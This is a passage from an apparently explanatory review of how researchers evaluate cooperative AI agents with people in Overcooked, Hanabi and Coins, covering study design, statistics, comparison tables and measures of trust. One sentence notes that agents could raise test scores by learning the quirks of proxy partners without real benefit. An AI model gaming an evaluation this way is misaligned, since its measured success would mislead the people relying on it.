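In an optional second test, agents predict the moves of real players, but their scores are barely related to how well they cooperate. The clone trained on the small public dataset predicted best of the methods compared but was the worst two-player partner. The human-model agent was the second-best partner despite being among the worst predictors. A good partner doesn't have to act like a person, and a program that usually predicts a person's next move correctly may still ruin the game with a few bad moves.

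The average can hide failures too. Other-Play had a median of 19 points with the two-player proxies but a mean of 13.91, so about half of its games went well and many of the others went very badly. People would probably find it harder to rely on than an agent that scores 14 every time.

Two proxies average 22.76 points together. The hybrid agent of Chirra and colleagues has since reached 21.75 with them, so the two-player test leaves little room to distinguish the best agents. Agents might improve further on this test by learning the proxies' quirks, much as language assistants can improve with simulated users without people noticing any benefit.

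### Designing a study with people

Researchers have to decide whether each participant will play with one type of agent or several. Carroll and colleagues gave each person a single type (a between-participants design), while *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* had every participant play with every type (a within-participants design).

The second design needs far fewer people. Suppose skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 soups per game, and luck adds a standard deviation of 2. With 20 people per agent in separate groups, the difference between two agents has a standard error of

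√(2 · (3² + 2²) / 20) ≈ 1.14 soups.

If the same 20 people play with both agents, differences in skill cancel out, and the standard error falls to √(2 · 2² / 20) ≈ 0.63. A study with separate groups would need 65 people per agent, or 130 in total, to be as precise.

Participants can also compare agents when they play with several, but they get better at the game with practice. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had each participant play three games with one agent and then three with another. Scores were higher in the second set (p = .009). The researchers varied which agent came first so that practice wouldn't always favor the same agent. Varying the order balances this effect but doesn't remove it, and habits learned with one partner may work badly with the next.

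The length of the test can decide which agent wins, as in the corridor, where the copying agent took the lead only at the third meeting. Many Overcooked studies are closer to a first meeting. Participants in the DeepMind study played 300-step games and changed partners often, while the studies by Jha et al. and Zhang et al. used 200-step games. These studies mostly measure how well an agent works with a stranger, but a person may use a real assistant for months.

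Researchers also need agents from several training runs. In the corridor, self-play could look as good as the best fixed rule or almost useless in a study with only one self-play agent, depending on which side that agent had settled on. Jha and colleagues therefore used an agent from a different run in each game. This is harder when training takes a lot of computation. Dizdarević and colleagues trained their Fictitious Co-Play agent for Hanabi only once, because it needed 144 partners, so its low score may partly reflect an unlucky run.

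To measure people's opinions, some researchers ask participants which of their last two partners they preferred, and others ask for ratings of trust, predictability or frustration. Jha and colleagues asked for seven ratings, which tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was about 0.87), so they may reflect little more than one overall impression. Ratings are also hard to compare across studies because the questions differ. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops two standard questionnaires using data from 409 people, including 94 who played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based program and a learned agent.

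### What the Overcooked studies compared

The table lists the main Overcooked studies that tested a new training method with people. "Human data" refers to training, not to the test.

| Study | People | Kitchens | Main rivals of the new agent | Did any agent use human data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues (2019) | 60 | 5 | Self-play, population-based training | Yes, the new agent |
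| *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) | 114 | 5 | Self-play, population training, human-model agent | Yes, a rival |
| *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) | 60 | 5 | FCP, MEP | No |
| Liang and colleagues (2024) | 80 | 2 | Human-model agent, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi | Yes, a rival and some new agents |
| Jha and colleagues (2025) | 80 | 2 | Self-play, FCP, E3T | No |
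| Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) | 40 | 2 | Human-model agent, MEP, GAMMA | Yes, a rival |
| Kang and colleagues (2026) | 40 | 5 | FCP, MEP, GAMMA | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 73 | 2 | FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC | No |

All eight studies include Counter Circuit, and four of them add only one other kitchen. Much of the evidence about working with people therefore comes from a single layout, where players carry onions around a counter or pass them over it. Even in this kitchen, the ranking of methods can differ between studies. FCP beat the human-model agent in the DeepMind study, but Liang and colleagues found the reverse.

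Such reversals make it risky to combine results from different studies. Zhang and colleagues did not test a plain self-play agent with people, so their study does not show that their agent is better than self-play. Their agent beat FCP, and FCP had beaten self-play in 2021, but the FCP agents in the two studies came from different training programs and may differ greatly in quality. Researchers who propose a new method also usually train its rivals, and they have more reason to tune their own agent. A direct comparison with a well-trained self-play agent is much stronger evidence.

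The participants also limit the conclusions. The DeepMind researchers, Jha and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Such participants are useful for testing agents with strangers, but they have little at stake beyond the payment and no continuing relationship with the agent. These studies can show, for example, that one agent earned more than another with paid strangers during a few minutes in two kitchens, but claims about people in general or about long partnerships need other evidence.

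### Equal scores, different partners

Siu and colleagues' 2021 study shows how much a game score can fail to measure. Its 29 participants played Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, a hand-written program that uses common human conventions, without knowing which was which. The researchers had expected Other-Play to score higher and be the more popular partner because it is trained to play with strangers.

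The scores did not differ significantly (p = .709). With so few people, this doesn't prove that the agents were equally good, and one participant's totals for the two agents differed by 57 points. But in direct comparisons, participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and considered it the better and more reliable player. Only mental workload showed no clear difference. Comments suggested that this was partly because some people had given up on working with Other-Play and so found it undemanding. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

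Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The difference was larger among the 19 participants who considered themselves experienced. They rated Other-Play lower than the 10 less experienced participants did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. A study that recruits mostly beginners could miss this problem. But the experiment compared only one learned agent with one hand-written program, so participants may have objected to this agent's unfamiliar conventions rather than to learned agents in general.

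In the 2025 study, Siu and colleagues looked for measures that could predict people's opinions of an agent before anyone played with it. They tested eight agents with 241 people. The score a person and an agent achieved together only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent, and self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors. Other predictors included how varied an agent's actions were and how often it made plainly good or bad moves, such as discarding a card that was playable according to the information it had.

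These findings are useful clues, but each measure taken without people has only one value per agent, so its correlations are based on eight data points, however many people take part. A few unusual agents could produce a strong correlation that would disappear with a different set of agents, and one of these eight chose its moves at random.

### Warmth and competence

People judge one another largely by warmth (whether someone's intentions seem good) and competence (whether they can carry them out). McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested whether these impressions also explain which agents people like. The 501 participants played Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both do best if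 they collect only their own colour, though each can gain by collecting every coin.

The researchers trained selfish agents to maximize only their own points, and prosocial agents to increase the other player's points as well. They made half of the agents clumsy by replacing half of those agents' actions with random ones. As intended, participants found the prosocial agents warmer and the agents without random actions more competent.

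In the first experiment, 101 people played with all four agents and repeatedly said which they preferred. Their scores explained about 36% of the variation in preferences, and their impressions of the agents' warmth and competence explained about 44%. Warmth made an agent more popular, but competence made it slightly less popular. A second experiment, which changed the points so that nobody could lose any, found the same pattern.

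In the third experiment, people made a choice instead of stating a preference. Each of 301 people played once with a single agent, then decided whether to play the next game with it or alone. Their impressions of the agent explained about 24% of the variation in this decision, and the score explained about 10%. People were more likely to stay with an agent they found warm, while competence made no clear difference. These results closely matched those of the first two experiments, which suggests that stated preferences are worth collecting even though stating them has no consequences for the person.

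Impressions had an advantage over the score in predicting choices, because the same person reported the impression and made the choice within minutes, and a general liking for the agent could influence both. The dislike of competence may also be specific to Coins, where a skilful selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins. In Overcooked, a skilful cook earns points for both players. Warmth may matter less in such a common-payoff game for the same reason, although people could still see an agent that blocks their way as unfriendly.

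### Measuring who helps whom

Opinions reveal little about how a team divides its work. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measures this from the record of a game. It describes every action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. For example, if one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action has created a condition for the second. The exchange counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a soup and the cooks aren't merely passing it back and forth.

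The researchers tested four agents with 31 people, after a pilot with five others. COLE is another method that trains with a population of artificial partners. In the table, an "ignored offer" is an item that the person put within reach and the agent did not use.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive exchanges | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive exchanges | Offers ignored |
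|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, teams with more exchanges scored more points (r = 0.81), and Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation there. But much of this correlation follows from the layout, because four items (three onions and a plate) have to cross the counter for every 20-point soup. COLE's average of 56.9 points equals about 2.8 soups, which require 11.4 exchanges, the same number as in the table. The other agents' averages also come to about four exchanges per soup.

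Counter Circuit is more informative because the cooks can choose whether to help each other. The correlation there was only 0.19. Teams with COLE served nearly four soups a game with fewer than two constructive exchanges, so the players worked mostly independently.

To see whether the agents could respond to a clear offer, the researchers also paired them with a program that kept putting onions on the counter for them. Teams with HSP or FCP served nothing. COLE and MEP scored 36 and 43 points but made fewer than one constructive exchange per game, compared with the 4.4 and 6.6 the researchers calculated for two players who both follow the plan. A high score with people may therefore depend on the person noticing that the agent won't help and doing the work another way.

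The number of exchanges is an incomplete measure of cooperation. Two cooks who stay out of each other's way may be cooperating well, and a person may put an onion down without meaning to offer it. When Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive exchanges to the training reward, agents made more of these exchanges, but their task scores stayed about the same. Biswas and colleagues have not reported whether people work better with these agents.

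### The same agent at two speeds

A self-play agent may also do badly with people because it moves too fast. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) separated speed from strategy by pairing people with the same self-play agent at one of two speeds. In Overcooked, 91 people played 20 games with the agent acting at every time step. Another 85 played with a version that waited between actions for as long as people do. The researchers compared these teams with 62 pairs of people and with pairs of copies of the agent.

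At full speed, people did more of every kind of work than the agent: filling pots, plating soup and delivering it. At human speed, the work was more evenly balanced and more clearly divided, with the agent doing more of the onion work and people doing more of the plating and delivery. The agent's policy had not changed, so the difference in timing is the most likely cause, although the two groups of people took part in separate studies.

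The effect on the score is harder to judge. The researchers report the ratio

score of the human-AI team / score of the better of the two other kinds of team,

which was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed. This looks like a sixfold improvement, but slowing the agent also made the pairs of copies much slower. They had far outscored the human pairs at full speed and only equalled them at human speed, so the ratio would have risen even if the human-AI teams had scored exactly the same. Roessling and colleagues themselves conclude that slowing the agent did not improve overall team performance. At human speed, the mixed teams still scored less than pairs of people (p = .04) and pairs of copies (p = .03).

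The comparison with human pairs may be slightly unfair to the agent. After excluding people who had missing data or did not do essential parts of the work, the researchers kept 124 of the 226 participants in human pairs, but 176 of the 210 who played with the agent. If the exclusions removed more of the weak human pairs, the remaining pairs would set too high a standard.

The agent had trained only with copies that moved as fast as it did, so when it played at full speed, a slower human partner was unfamiliar even if the person used a familiar strategy. If a study compares a new agent with a full-speed self-play agent, part of the new agent's advantage could therefore come from timing rather than from its training method. Including a slowed version of the self-play agent would show how much of the advantage remains.
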